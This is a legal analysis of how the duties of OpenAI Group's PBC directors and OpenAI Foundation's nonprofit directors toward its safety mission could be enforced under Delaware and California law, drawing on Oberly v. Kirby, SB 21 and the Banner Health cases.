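Investors who dislike the board's decisions have one other option. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any 12-month period. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

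A stock market listing would change who can sue more than any reform now under discussion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that OpenAI would probably have published its own registration statement by the time Anthropic priced its shares. On the day OpenAI Group lists, the stake needed to sue would fall from billions of dollars to $2 million. A single long-serving engineer or a foundation that funds safety research might then qualify. Under section 327, an employee who already owned stock in July could bring a derivative suit over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but someone who first bought at the listing could not.

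### Does the threshold cover OpenAI's safety and security clause?

Section 367 applies to suits that enforce "the balancing requirement". OpenAI's safety and security clause replaces balancing with an instruction to consider only the mission. A stockholder with one share could therefore argue that Section 367's minimum holding does not apply to a suit on the clause, because the suit enforces the certificate of incorporation.

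The directors would argue that the clause is OpenAI's way of carrying out section 365(a), because it begins by referring to "the appropriate balance" of the statutory factors. On that reading, a suit to enforce the clause is a suit to enforce the balancing requirement. They could add that the legislature broadened section 367 in 2020 to stop plaintiffs from avoiding that section's threshold by relabelling their claims.

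Whether the 2% threshold applies may depend on why the clause is valid. If it is valid because OpenAI Group balances the three interests across its business as a whole, the clause is part of that balancing. A suit to enforce it then looks like a suit to enforce the balancing requirement, and the plaintiff needs 2% of the shares. If the clause is valid because section 141(a) lets a certificate displace balancing, the threshold shouldn't apply. But that is the weaker argument for the clause's validity, and a stockholder with less than 2% would have to rely on it.

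No reported decision appears to resolve whether section 367's ownership threshold applies to every suit about a public benefit or only to suits enforcing the one requirement it names. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* easily cleared the threshold, so Cook had no reason to mention the section. The wording favors a plaintiff who argues for the narrower reading, since the legislature could easily have covered every such suit but named only one requirement. A court worried about suits by holders of a single share against a company of OpenAI's size might still prefer the broader reading.

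### Injunctions and damages

A plaintiff who is allowed to sue can ask for damages or for an injunction, a court order requiring the directors to do something or to stop. An injunction suits a mission claim better because it can prevent the harm. But the plaintiff has to learn of the directors' decision in time, and companies rarely disclose an internal safety dispute before a launch.

Lawsuits can also be too slow to help. MPower's board signed its financing on 28 March 2025, and the stockholders sued on 6 August. The court refused their request to expedite the case. They dropped their separate request for an injunction at the hearing in April 2026, and Cook dismissed the rest in July, almost a year after they had sued. At that pace, a dispute over a three-month delay would outlast the delay itself. A court can move much faster, but a plaintiff has to persuade it that the claim is strong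 and the harm imminent.

The drawback of damages is that they compensate the company, which often makes money from an early release. In the San Francisco example, the company earns $300 million more by releasing now than by waiting. If no attack follows, it has no loss to recover. If an attack follows and costs the company $1 billion, a derivative suit could seek that sum for the company, but the damages would not include the $15 billion that everyone else loses.

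### Exculpation and section 365(c)

Even when the company has suffered a loss, its directors will probably not have to pay for it. Section 102(b)(7) lets a certificate of incorporation include a clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, including gross negligence. The clause can't cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. Most large companies have one, and OpenAI Group's is in Article VIII of its certificate.

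Under Laster's reasoning in *McRitchie*, directors of an ordinary corporation who deliberately pursued the wrong objective could lose their exculpation under the exception for bad faith. PBC directors who deliberately ignore the public benefit might lose theirs too.

Section 365(c) prevents that. Unless a director has a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation or of section 145, which lets a company cover the legal costs of directors who acted in good faith. A PBC director who knowingly sacrifices the company's mission to benefit stockholders therefore very probably will not have to pay damages, although a director of an ordinary company who knowingly puts a cause ahead of its stockholders may have to.

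Under the 2013 act, exculpation did not cover a failure to balance that amounted to bad faith, unless the company's certificate added that protection. The protection now applies by default, unless the certificate removes it. OpenAI Group's safety and security clause does not appear to remove it. But if the clause is separate from the balancing requirement, section 365(c) would not apply to a breach of it, and a director who knowingly disobeyed it might have to pay damages.

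Courts have also not settled whose conflict matters. Cook noted in *Drakes Landing* that section 365(c) might refer either to only the directors who made the decision or to the entire board. He left the point open because the defendants had not relied on the section, but he observed that a director is not conflicted merely because an interested investor chose them. At OpenAI Group, a director who also ran a company selling chips to OpenAI might be conflicted over a launch that needed more chips, but not necessarily over every safety decision.

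Exculpation does not prevent an injunction, at least in theory. In a derivative suit, however, the stockholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. One way to show futility is that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in 2021 that exculpated claims don't create that likelihood. A board with no personal stake in the decision could then refuse to sue, and a court would usually respect its refusal. The stockholder would do better with a direct claim, which requires no demand on the board. Section 367 mentions individual suits, which suggests that the legislature thought some balancing claims could be direct, but no court seems to have decided which.

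Cook compared the wording of the main protections and found that they differ in what they leave open.

| Protection | Injunction | Damages from directors | Claims against outsiders who helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 365(b) safe harbor, for informed and disinterested balancing | Barred | Barred | Barred, because there was no breach |
| Section 144 safe harbor, for properly approved transactions with a conflict | Barred | Barred | May survive |
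| Exculpation under section 102(b)(7) | Possible | Barred | Survive |

The claim in the last row gives a plaintiff some leverage. If directors released a model without reading the safety report and fell outside the safe harbor, exculpation would protect them, but it would not protect a bank or major customer that had knowingly helped them breach their duty.

### The 2025 amendments

In March 2025, Delaware amended sections 144 and 220 through Senate Bill 21. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026), the state wanted to counter the impression that companies were leaving.

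The safe harbor in section 144 also covers deals with a controlling stockholder. For most such deals, approval by a committee of disinterested directors or by a vote of disinterested stockholders now rules out both an injunction and damages. Greco and Guarnera note that a deal taking the company private needs both approvals. Whoever approves the deal must be properly informed.

This has little bearing on an ordinary decision to release a model, because no director is on the other side of a deal. It could matter a great deal if the OpenAI Foundation traded away some of its powers. The Foundation is a controlling stockholder because it can choose the whole board. Microsoft is not, because it can't elect a majority of the board and has less than the one-third of the voting power that the statute requires of such a holder.

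Suppose the Foundation offered to give up the Safety and Security Committee's approval right in return for more shares in OpenAI Group. A disinterested committee would be hard to assemble, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. A vote of the other stockholders would be simpler. They would probably be glad to approve, because the right can cost them money, and their approval would protect the deal from a stockholder's suit. Section 144 is designed to stop controlling stockholders from cheating the others, and it gives the public no separate protection when both groups benefit from weakening the mission.

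The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendment on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*, a challenge brought by stockholders in another company. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that the court held that the safe harbors do not unconstitutionally take away the Court of Chancery's power to grant equitable relief, such as injunctions. The court also held that the legislature could apply them to claims that had arisen before the law passed.

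The *Drakes Landing* plaintiffs never used their right to inspect company records under Section 220, but that right may matter more to a mission suit. Since the amendment, stockholders can generally get formal documents, such as board minutes, papers given to directors and directors' independence questionnaires. They can rarely get emails or chat messages unless the company failed to keep proper minutes or they can show a compelling need.

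Minutes and board papers are the most useful records for a claim about what directors considered. A stockholder could ask for any paper that OpenAI Group's board received in July about stopping the cybersecurity tests. Messages among the employees who chose to resume the tests would be much harder to get. The available records also include governance contracts made under section 122(18). If OpenAI's unpublished contract on the committee's approval right is one of these, a stockholder with a proper purpose could ask to see it.

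Stockholders don't need a minimum holding to inspect a company's records. But Delaware courts have refused records to stockholders who wanted evidence for a suit they had no right to bring, and a company could cite those decisions against a stockholder with less than 2%. The stockholder might answer that they wanted to show the records to other stockholders so that together they could reach 2%.

### Goldblatt's objection

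Lawyers usually defend these protections as a way to let directors spend money on a public benefit without fear of their investors. *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (Goldblatt, 2026) argues that they have the opposite effect at OpenAI. The legislature designed the PBC for profit-making companies that wanted to add a purpose, whereas OpenAI was a mission-driven organisation that used the form to allow for profit.

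According to Goldblatt, this inversion means that a protection for directors who put the mission ahead of profit now covers directors who do the reverse. Goldblatt adds that exculpation protects the decisions that most need scrutiny in a company that began with a mission, and that courts have no standard for judging the directors' balancing, because a goal like benefiting humanity is so diffuse and the profit motive is newly legitimate.

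Others had raised a similar concern before the restructuring. *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?* (Pioneers Post, 2024) quoted experts who feared that Delaware's amendments would shield Altman from accountability. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that holds most of the stock in the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that PBC boards can invoke competing aims to protect their decisions from real scrutiny. His concern carries some weight because Patagonia is among the best-known PBCs.

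The argument about exculpation seems right, because section 365(c) protects a board that knowingly abandons its public benefit, and it is hard to see how that helps a mission. The argument that courts have no benchmark is strongest for pricing, hiring and other matters where OpenAI Group's directors balance competing interests. On safety, the certificate at least specifies which interests the directors are to exclude. Goldblatt's comparison may also overstate how enforceable the old LLC's duty was, because the LLC's investors had little reason to sue for more caution.

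Goldblatt doubts that stricter PBC rules would solve the problem, since commercial pressure can build for years without producing a decision that anyone could challenge. The main evidence is a confrontation with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which has the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of the companies' leaders. One episode involving two companies can't establish that legal form is unimportant. The PBC statute may have helped Anthropic, because an investor suing over lost government business would have had to overcome the section 365(b) safe harbor.

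### Would more liability help?

Making Delaware PBC directors liable for damages whenever they balanced competing interests wrongly would not necessarily help the mission. Most outside directors work part-time, and a single bad release could cost a company more than its outside directors own between them. Capable people might refuse to serve, and those who stayed might give more weight to their lawyers' advice than to the safety report.

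Investors would also use the wider liability to challenge delays made for safety. In the San Francisco example, a stockholder with 2% bears $6 million of the $300 million cost of waiting and gets $600,000 of the expected $30 million saving. Before anyone knows whether an attack will happen, that stockholder has ten times as much financial reason to challenge the delay as to challenge the release. At OpenAI Group, almost nobody but the largest investors can sue over balancing, so removing the directors' protection would mostly help those investors challenge cautious decisions.

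Fried and Reiter worry that OpenAI's mission-minded directors will do too much, while Goldblatt worries that directors will do too little. Both can be right, because the law protects whoever controls the board, regardless of how they use that control.

These are good reasons to protect directors who make an honest mistake or give up profit for safety, but much weaker reasons to protect those who knowingly ignore the public benefit. A company can treat the two differently because section 365(c) makes an exception where "the certificate of incorporation so provides". The certificate could treat a knowing refusal to consider the mission as a breach of loyalty and leave directors exculpated for everything else. Investors could not use that clause to challenge a delay.

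Someone would still need enough stock to sue, and section 367 has no similar exception for certificates of incorporation. A young company could address this by giving an independent safety charity 2% of its stock while the stock is cheap, along with a right to more shares whenever the company issues new ones. At OpenAI Group's October 2025 valuation, a 2% stake would be worth $10 billion.

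## What directors of a Delaware nonprofit owe to its purpose

The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI Group's directors, has no stockholders, so its own directors do not have to balance investors' returns against the mission. Enforcing their duty to the mission does not require owning $10 billion of stock. That duty is stronger than any the PBC statute imposes, but very few people can enforce it, and it depends on a purpose clause whose breach is hard to prove.

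### *Oberly v. Kirby* and the special duty

The Foundation is a charitable nonstock corporation run for the benefit of people who have no vote. Its directors choose their own successors, whereas at some charities members elect the directors, much as stockholders would.

The leading case on what directors of a Delaware nonprofit owe to its purpose is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Fred M. Kirby set up a family foundation in 1931 for religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes. By the 1980s his grandson, also called Fred, was its only member, although the certificate of incorporation required three. In 1984 the younger Fred secretly made his wife and four children members. His three siblings, who were also directors, found out two years later and passed a bylaw replacing the new members with themselves. Fred's family then voted them off the board.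 The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general, Charles Oberly, joined the case.

Fred won. The court held that he owed duties to the foundation and none to his siblings, and that he had neither harmed the charity nor profited from his conduct. It also set a standard for later cases, under which judges may not second-guess a charity board's valid decisions any more than a business board's. But because a charity has a limited purpose, those in charge have a "special duty" to pursue its goals and protect its assets. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, or endangers the assets, violates the certificate and is ultra vires (beyond the corporation's powers).

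Nonprofit lawyers often recognise a duty of obedience to the organisation's purpose, in addition to the duties of care and loyalty. *Oberly* does not use that term. The special duty requires much of the same conduct, but the court derived it from the certificate and ordinary corporate law. A plaintiff in Delaware would do better to allege disloyalty and an ultra vires act than breach of a separate duty of obedience.

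The special duty can matter even when directors are independent and well informed. At a PBC, directors who meet those two conditions nearly always qualify for the section 365(b) safe harbor. But the Delaware Supreme Court wrote in a footnote that if a charity's disinterested directors approve a transaction that clearly threatens its purpose, their approval is not legally binding.

The attorney general had asked the court to apply the stricter rules of trust law, which almost forbid trustees to make deals in which they have a personal interest. The court refused because a founder who sets up a corporation instead of a trust has chosen more flexible rules. OpenAI's founders also chose a corporation.

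### Could a board breach the Foundation's purpose?

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* quotes the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate, which is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. The restructuring kept that purpose and gave OpenAI Group the same one. The nonprofit's certificate also states that the resulting technology will benefit the public, and that the corporation will seek to distribute it for the public benefit "when applicable". The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes the 2015 version as saying that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", a promise no company with investors could make.

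OpenAI's purpose is much vaguer than most charities' purposes. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Gassis v. Corkery* (2014) concerned a dispute over a fund for war victims in Sudan. The fund's certificate described its purpose as "including, but not limited to" supplying food, medicine and schools to the people of the Nuba Mountains. The local Catholic bishop, Macram Max Gassis, argued that this confined the fund to that region, while other directors wanted to pay for projects elsewhere. Even with that loose wording, a judge could check how much the fund had spent in the Nuba Mountains, whereas nobody can count benefits to all of humanity in the same way. OpenAI's clause also uses the word "including", so research is one example of how to pursue the purpose, and the Foundation could stop doing any.

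A board could still breach its duty to the purpose. Building a concert hall would have nothing to do with artificial general intelligence. Giving one government or one family exclusive use of the technology would not benefit "all" of humanity. Approving a release that the directors expected to do more harm than good would directly contradict the purpose.

Proving the last of these would be difficult, because honest directors can disagree about whether humanity gains more from speed or caution. A disaster after a release would not show what they believed beforehand. A plaintiff would need evidence that the directors expected net harm, never asked about it, or decided on some other ground. Minutes of the Safety and Security Committee would probably be enough if they recorded that its members found the testers' warning convincing but approved the model because a stock market listing was two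 weeks away. If the committee had instead heard from two experts who disagreed and sided with the more optimistic one, a court would very probably defer to it.

Giving up control is easier to judge, because a court can compare what the charity had before with what it has afterwards. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's first restructuring plan in April 2025, applied the *Oberly* test this way, arguing that removing the nonprofit's control over how artificial general intelligence is developed would be a palpable and identifiable threat to its purpose. No court ruled on the argument, because OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general.

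### Who can enforce the duty

Delaware's attorney general is the main enforcer and represents a charity's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice describes the beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general's power comes from common law, so it requires neither stock nor the board's permission. The court can remove a charity's unfaithful directors, whereas at a business corporation it would normally leave removal to the stockholders. *Oberly* notes that the court's power to remove directors is particularly important when the people who would elect a replacement are close to the wrongdoer, as they may well be on a board that elects itself.

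This arrangement is weak because enforcement depends almost entirely on the attorney general. Oberly himself complained that beneficiaries should not have to rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The Delaware Supreme Court answered that Delaware law gives the attorney general the job of protecting them, and that an attorney general who does not challenge a conflicted transaction in effect ratifies it on their behalf. On that reasoning, Attorney General Kathy Jennings's Statement of No Objection would make it hard for a successor to challenge the 2025 restructuring, but not what the directors have done since.

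Jennings's office had enough money in 2025 to hire outside lawyers and an investment bank for its year-long review. But Not For Private Gain pointed out in May 2025 that an attorney general's authority over the mission extends only to the nonprofit's board. Jennings could ask a court to make the Foundation's directors use their powers over OpenAI Group, but she apparently could not sue the Group's directors for poorly balancing the mission against other interests.

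Other people have weaker claims or none:

- **Members** can vote directors out. *Oberly* compares their position to that of stockholders, which suggests that they could also sue on the charity's behalf. The Foundation's self-perpetuating board makes this route unlikely there.
- **Fellow directors** can sue, and *Oberly* allowed even ousted directors to seek review, limited to harm to the charity or private benefit to the person they accused. But in *Gassis* the board had validly removed the bishop by a two-thirds vote, and the court held that he therefore could not challenge who else sat on it. A dissenting director may have to act before the others do.
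- **Donors** normally cannot sue. *Oberly* does not rule on this directly, but it describes a gift to a charitable corporation as an outright gift. The Kirby foundation's largest later donor had written in 1966 that he hoped the family would go on managing it together, and the court gave his letter no legal weight because the certificate contained nothing of the kind. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, brought his case in California.
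- **The public** has to rely on the attorney general. The hospital attacked with a new model is part of humanity, but that gives it no right to sue the Foundation's directors.

### How the Foundation must use its votes

The Foundation's Class N stock gives it the power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors, and the Foundation's directors must use that stock for the mission. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires them to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", and Delaware law probably requires the same. In Oberly v. Kirby, Delaware's Attorney General complained that Fred Kirby had used the Kirby foundation's shares to elect himself to the boards of four companies, including American Express and Woolworth. The court knew of no rule that stopped a charity's directors from voting its shares however they liked, unless the vote threatened or harmed the charity.

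That exception matters more at OpenAI. The Kirby foundation held its shares as investments, so a bad vote would mainly have cost it money. The OpenAI Foundation holds Class N stock to control how OpenAI Group develops AI. If it elected a director who planned to ignore safety, it could harm its own purpose even if its shares gained value. Fried and Reiter think the attorneys general could apparently intervene if the Foundation appointed such a director or failed to remove one.

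A failure to remove a director would be harder to challenge. Fred had left two memberships vacant for eleven years, and the court thought that a timely suit to make him fill them would have succeeded, because the certificate required at least three members. The memorandum gives the Foundation the power to remove OpenAI Group's directors but does not specify when it must do so, so a court would have to find that keeping a particular director threatened the purpose.

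The Foundation also controls a company that may lawfully put profit first in some decisions. In its 2024 tax filing, OpenAI's nonprofit stated that each of its related organisations was "legally bound" to pursue its mission. Since the restructuring, OpenAI Group is fully bound to do so only on safety and security. If the Group's directors set a price that suits investors but shuts out poor countries, they may still have balanced the three interests properly. The Foundation's directors must nevertheless consider whether keeping the Group's directors in office serves humanity. They may reasonably conclude that it does, because a company that never favoured its investors would struggle to raise money.

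### What the Foundation owes other stockholders

Under *Oberly*, a controlling stockholder also has duties to act fairly and loyally towards the corporation and its other shareholders, without regard to self-interest. These duties would rarely stop the Foundation from blocking a dangerous model because, as Fried and Reiter explain, a veto made for the mission is consistent with how OpenAI Group itself defines its interests on safety.

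The duties matter more when the Foundation takes something from the company. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, products and staff without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Investors would have little ground to object to engineers helping the Safety and Security Committee, but a better case if the Foundation demanded a quarter of the company's computing power for an unrelated project.

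The Foundation could also breach the other half of the special duty, to protect the charity's assets, by being too generous to the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) raises two examples, including the Foundation's decision in June 2026 to become a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed as companies. If the Foundation pays $100 that OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Group's other stockholders keep $74 of the saving.

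In the second example, which involves far more money, OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, but it has not said where its own shares would come from. If OpenAI Group issued new shares, every holder's stake would shrink, and the Foundation's would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, its stake would fall to 21% and the other investors would lose nothing. A charity can give property away to further its purpose, but its directors would need a good explanation of why it alone should give up shares.

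### Directors on both boards

A deal between the Foundation and OpenAI Group would probably get the same scrutiny as another transaction did in *Oberly*. Fred ran both the Kirby foundation and Alleghany, a company whose stock made up 80% of the foundation's assets. Federal tax law pressured the foundation to sell most of that stock, so in 1985 it exchanged about 1.1 million Alleghany shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Fred and his brother sat on both boards, and all four of the foundation's directors personally owned large blocks of Alleghany stock.

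The two men had abstained from Alleghany's vote, but they had voted for the exchange as directors of the foundation, and no independent committee was possible, so the court applied the entire fairness test. The exchange passed because the foundation's lawyer had bargained hard for over a month and got the market price, when other buyers would probably have demanded a discount.

At OpenAI, only Zico Kolter and any other director who sits solely on the Foundation's board could form a committee free of this overlap. The attorney general could still challenge a deal they approved, because under *Oberly*, courts review such committees more closely in a charity than in a business.

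Most decisions are not deals between the two organisations, so entire fairness would not normally apply to them. Directors who sit on both boards still face a difficulty, because they have to reason differently on each.

| | As a director of OpenAI Group | As a director of the OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security | Considers only the mission | Considers only the mission |
| On other matters | Balances the mission, stockholders and people affected | Considers only the mission |
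| A rise in the value of the Foundation's shares | Apparently excluded on safety, because the Foundation is a stockholder | Counts only as a means to the mission |
| Main enforcer | Stockholders who together meet the ownership threshold | The attorney general |

The restructuring agreements require directors who sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group to take yearly training on how their duties to the two differ. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer helps provide it. The California Attorney General's memorandum describes the training's aim as ensuring "that their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is right for the Foundation but incomplete for OpenAI Group, whose directors also have obligations to investors on matters other than safety.

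Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors can keep their roles on the two boards separate, and warns that if they are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to replace them is of little use. The directors would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Two who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This gives them another reason to want a good product soon, though it does not prove disloyalty.

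### When a risky release makes the charity richer

Suppose OpenAI Group faces the same choice as the San Francisco company. Releasing the model now instead of in three months would gain the company an expected $270 million but cost everyone else an expected $450 million. One director sits on both boards and on the Safety and Security Committee. She favours the release because the Foundation's 26% stake in the company would gain about $70 million, which the Foundation could spend on curing diseases.

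OpenAI has often argued that money serves the mission. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defended its restructuring plan partly by arguing that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit more resources. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, likewise says the restructuring opened the way to significant resources. The OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. If money from the shareholding can save lives, a director who ignored it would be ignoring part of the benefit to humanity.

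By the director's reasoning, the release serves humanity on balance if the Foundation's extra $70 million does more than $450 million of good, or about $6.40 for every dollar. That return is not absurd, since a successful vaccine can be worth many times what it cost.

However, the Foundation is not short of money. Not For Private Gain put its stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026 and reported that the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. That is about 0.5% of the stake, while a private foundation would have to spend 5%, or about $10 billion. The Foundation could probably already afford anything that another $70 million in stock would pay for. The director could reply that shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash, but that argument will be much weaker if OpenAI Group goes public.

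The OpenAI Foundation's purpose concerns the effects of the product that earns its money, so it cannot treat its income as a benefit without counting the harm done in earning it. The charitable trust that controls The Hershey Company does not face this problem, because it uses its income to support a school and selling more chocolate does not endanger the pupils. Fried and Reiter explain that its trustees have a duty to maintain that income, and would breach that duty by appointing directors who put other aims ahead of profit.

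The April 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. The same reasoning applies to some releases. Grants might make up for a moderate rise in the risk of a cyberattack, but not for an irreversible catastrophe. If any gain in the Foundation's wealth could justify a release, directors with a duty to the mission would make much the same decisions as directors with a duty to stockholders.

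The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was valued at $500 billion at the restructuring, so a tenfold rise would imply a valuation of roughly $5 trillion. If the price were just short of the target as the deadline approached, one successful launch could be worth far more to the Foundation than 26% of the profit. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

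If the attorney general sued, the director would probably win on these numbers, provided she had compared the likely grants with the likely harm. A three-point rise in the chance of a serious cyberattack is identifiable, but a judge might well hesitate to call it a palpable threat to humanity's benefit from AI. The director's defense would be much weaker if the testers had warned of a pandemic, or if she had considered the $70 million but never asked about the $450 million.

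Her vote on OpenAI Group's board is harder to defend. On that board, the safety and security clause forbids her to consider stockholders' financial interests, and the Foundation is a stockholder. The clause seems to exclude considering a rise in the value of a stockholder's stake, though she could argue that she was thinking of the patients and not the shares. She would be safer leaving the stake out of her reasoning on both boards and asking only whether releasing the model would itself do more good than harm.

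## Whether California can hold a Delaware nonprofit to its mission

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California. If its directors abandon the mission, Delaware's attorney general can sue them. California's attorney general also claims the power to supervise the foundation, and in October 2025 obtained a signed agreement from it. The mission therefore has a second public enforcer, although the duties California can enforce still come mostly from Delaware law.

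### The Supervision Act

According to the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI, the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (Government Code section 12580 and following) gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, protecting charitable assets and ensuring that charities comply with their founding documents. Citing sections 12582.1 and 12588, the memorandum states that this supervision extends to nonprofits incorporated outside California that do business or hold assets in the state, including OpenAI's nonprofit.

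A state can supervise a charity without setting its directors' duties, so California's oversight need not contradict the internal affairs doctrine. If the attorney general questions whether the Foundation is following its certificate of incorporation, a Delaware document, a California judge could decide by applying Delaware law. California's corporate statutes support that approach. Grumbach (2005) explains in *Whither Internal Affairs* that section 6910 of the Corporations Code subjects foreign nonprofits to the state's general rules for foreign corporations, except section 2115. Those rules include section 2116, which applies the law of the place of incorporation to a director's breach of duty.

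A conflict can arise when California adds rules of its own. In 2004 it amended the Act to require an audit committee at charities with more than $2 million in annual revenue. The attorney general interpreted the Act to cover any charity incorporated elsewhere that asked Californians for donations, even by mail. Delaware had no rule on audit committees, so a Delaware charity could satisfy both states. Grumbach thought a constitutional challenge might have to wait for a law that contradicted California's. The two states differ more sharply on who may sue. A donor normally can't enforce a Delaware charity's purpose, but California courts have let some donors do so.

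Grumbach looked for cases applying the internal affairs doctrine to nonprofits in California, New York and Massachusetts and found none. One reason to apply it less strictly to nonprofits is that they have no shareholders who bought in reliance on one state's law. Another is that often only overworked attorneys general watch their boards. But a charity with offices in ten states can't easily follow ten sets of governance rules. Grumbach concluded that a state should impose its own rules on a foreign charity only where the conduct has an "immense impact" there.

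California's ties to OpenAI are strong enough to meet the usual constitutional test for applying a state's law. In *Allstate v. Hague* (1981), the US Supreme Court required contacts with the state significant enough that applying its law is neither arbitrary nor unfair. The Delaware Supreme Court took a stricter view in *VantagePoint*, but based it partly on what stockholders are entitled to expect, and the Foundation has no stockholders.

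### A trust over property

California can also base a claim on the charity's property. Unlike a director's duty, which comes with the office, a charitable trust attaches to particular property, and whoever holds that property must use it for the charitable purpose.

Suppose a donor gives a Delaware AI charity $10 million solely to test models for dangerous abilities, and the board spends it on advertising. The directors may have breached the duties they owe the charity under Delaware law. The charity may also have breached a trust over the $10 million. If the charity had merged into another before spending the money, the other charity would also have had to use it for testing.

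A gift to a charity usually creates no trust unless the donor names a particular use. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, which the federal court relied on in *Musk v. Altman* (2026), treats a gift for the charity's general purposes as an outright gift, but a gift for something specific, such as medical research, as creating a trust.

California law may go further. In *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), a tax exemption case, the state's supreme court wrote that a corporation organised solely for charity holds all its assets in trust for its declared purposes, even if donors gave no instructions. On that view, the OpenAI Foundation holds all its assets in trust to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. But the Kansas Supreme Court held in 1998 that corporate law, not trust law, governed a nonprofit that ran a hospital, and in *Oberly* the Delaware Supreme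 Court refused to hold a charity's directors to the stricter rules for trustees.

A trust of the *Pacific Home* kind would give a California judge a reason to apply California law. In the cases before *Lidow* where California law prevailed over the internal affairs doctrine, the California rule came from outside corporate law, as a trust-law rule would. The trust would not make the mission any clearer, because it takes its purpose from the certificate.

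The trust would cover only what the Foundation owns. *Musk v. Altman* records that OpenAI set up its for-profit in 2019 and then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it. The Foundation's main asset is now its stake in OpenAI Group. A trust over that stake could restrict how the Foundation votes or sells its shares, but it would not make OpenAI Group's directors trustees of the company's models.

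### The Banner Health cases

Two attorneys general tested the property argument against an out-of-state nonprofit in the early 2000s. Banner Health, which ran hospitals and nursing homes in several states, moved its incorporation from North Dakota to Arizona in 2001. The next year it sold its facilities in North and South Dakota to other nonprofits and planned to spend the proceeds in Arizona and Colorado, where its business was growing.

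South Dakota's attorney general argued that the money had to stay in the towns that had helped pay for the facilities. Residents of one such town, Gregory, had raised $400,000 for a hospital in 1975. Banner asked a federal court to declare that only South Dakota's nonprofit corporation law governed the sales. The federal court asked the state's highest court whether a trust could exist without an express agreement.

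In *Banner Health System v. Long* (2003), the South Dakota Supreme Court held that trust law could still apply to a nonprofit corporation, because nothing in the nonprofit statutes showed that the legislature had meant to displace it. The court rejected the attorney general's broadest theory, that a trust arises automatically whenever a gift has a narrower purpose than the charity receiving it. But it held that a judge could impose a trust if the attorney general proved that Banner had unjustly enriched itself at the towns' expense or had breached a fiduciary duty.

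A change to a charity's founding documents could also justify a trust. An earlier owner of several facilities had promised in its articles of incorporation that local communities would get its assets if it dissolved, but it later deleted the promise. The court thought a trust might still cover assets donated before the change, because otherwise a charity could abandon its original purpose and leave its donors with no recourse. By the same reasoning, if the OpenAI Foundation changed its purpose, California could argue that property the Foundation held before the change remained committed to the old purpose.

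The court did not discuss the internal affairs doctrine. Banner was an Arizona corporation, but it relied on South Dakota's nonprofit statutes rather than Arizona's, so the court only had to choose between two bodies of South Dakota law. The decision is good support for a state's claim to a foreign charity's local property, but much weaker support for a state's attempt to rewrite the duties of the charity's directors.

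North Dakota's attorney general, Wayne Stenehjem, sued Banner in November 2002. He argued that the facilities had received donations from residents and tax breaks from the state (Thompson 2002, *Stenehjem sues Banner Health*). A state trial court dismissed the claim. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Charitable Trust Doctrine Lessons and Aftermath of Banner Health*, the court agreed that trust statutes can apply to nonprofits but found that donations had not created the fiduciary or confidential relationship that this kind of trust requires. That account, which Banner's lead lawyer co-wrote, reports no ruling on the internal affairs doctrine either.

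North Dakota's current nonprofit statute (North Dakota Century Code, *Foreign corporation*) leaves a foreign nonprofit's internal affairs to the law of its home state. Such a statute gives an attorney general good reason to claim the nonprofit's property instead of challenging its directors' decisions. Banner settled with both states by early 2004, paying $1 million for health care in North Dakota and $1.8 million in South Dakota. No court ever decided that Banner held any particular asset in trust.

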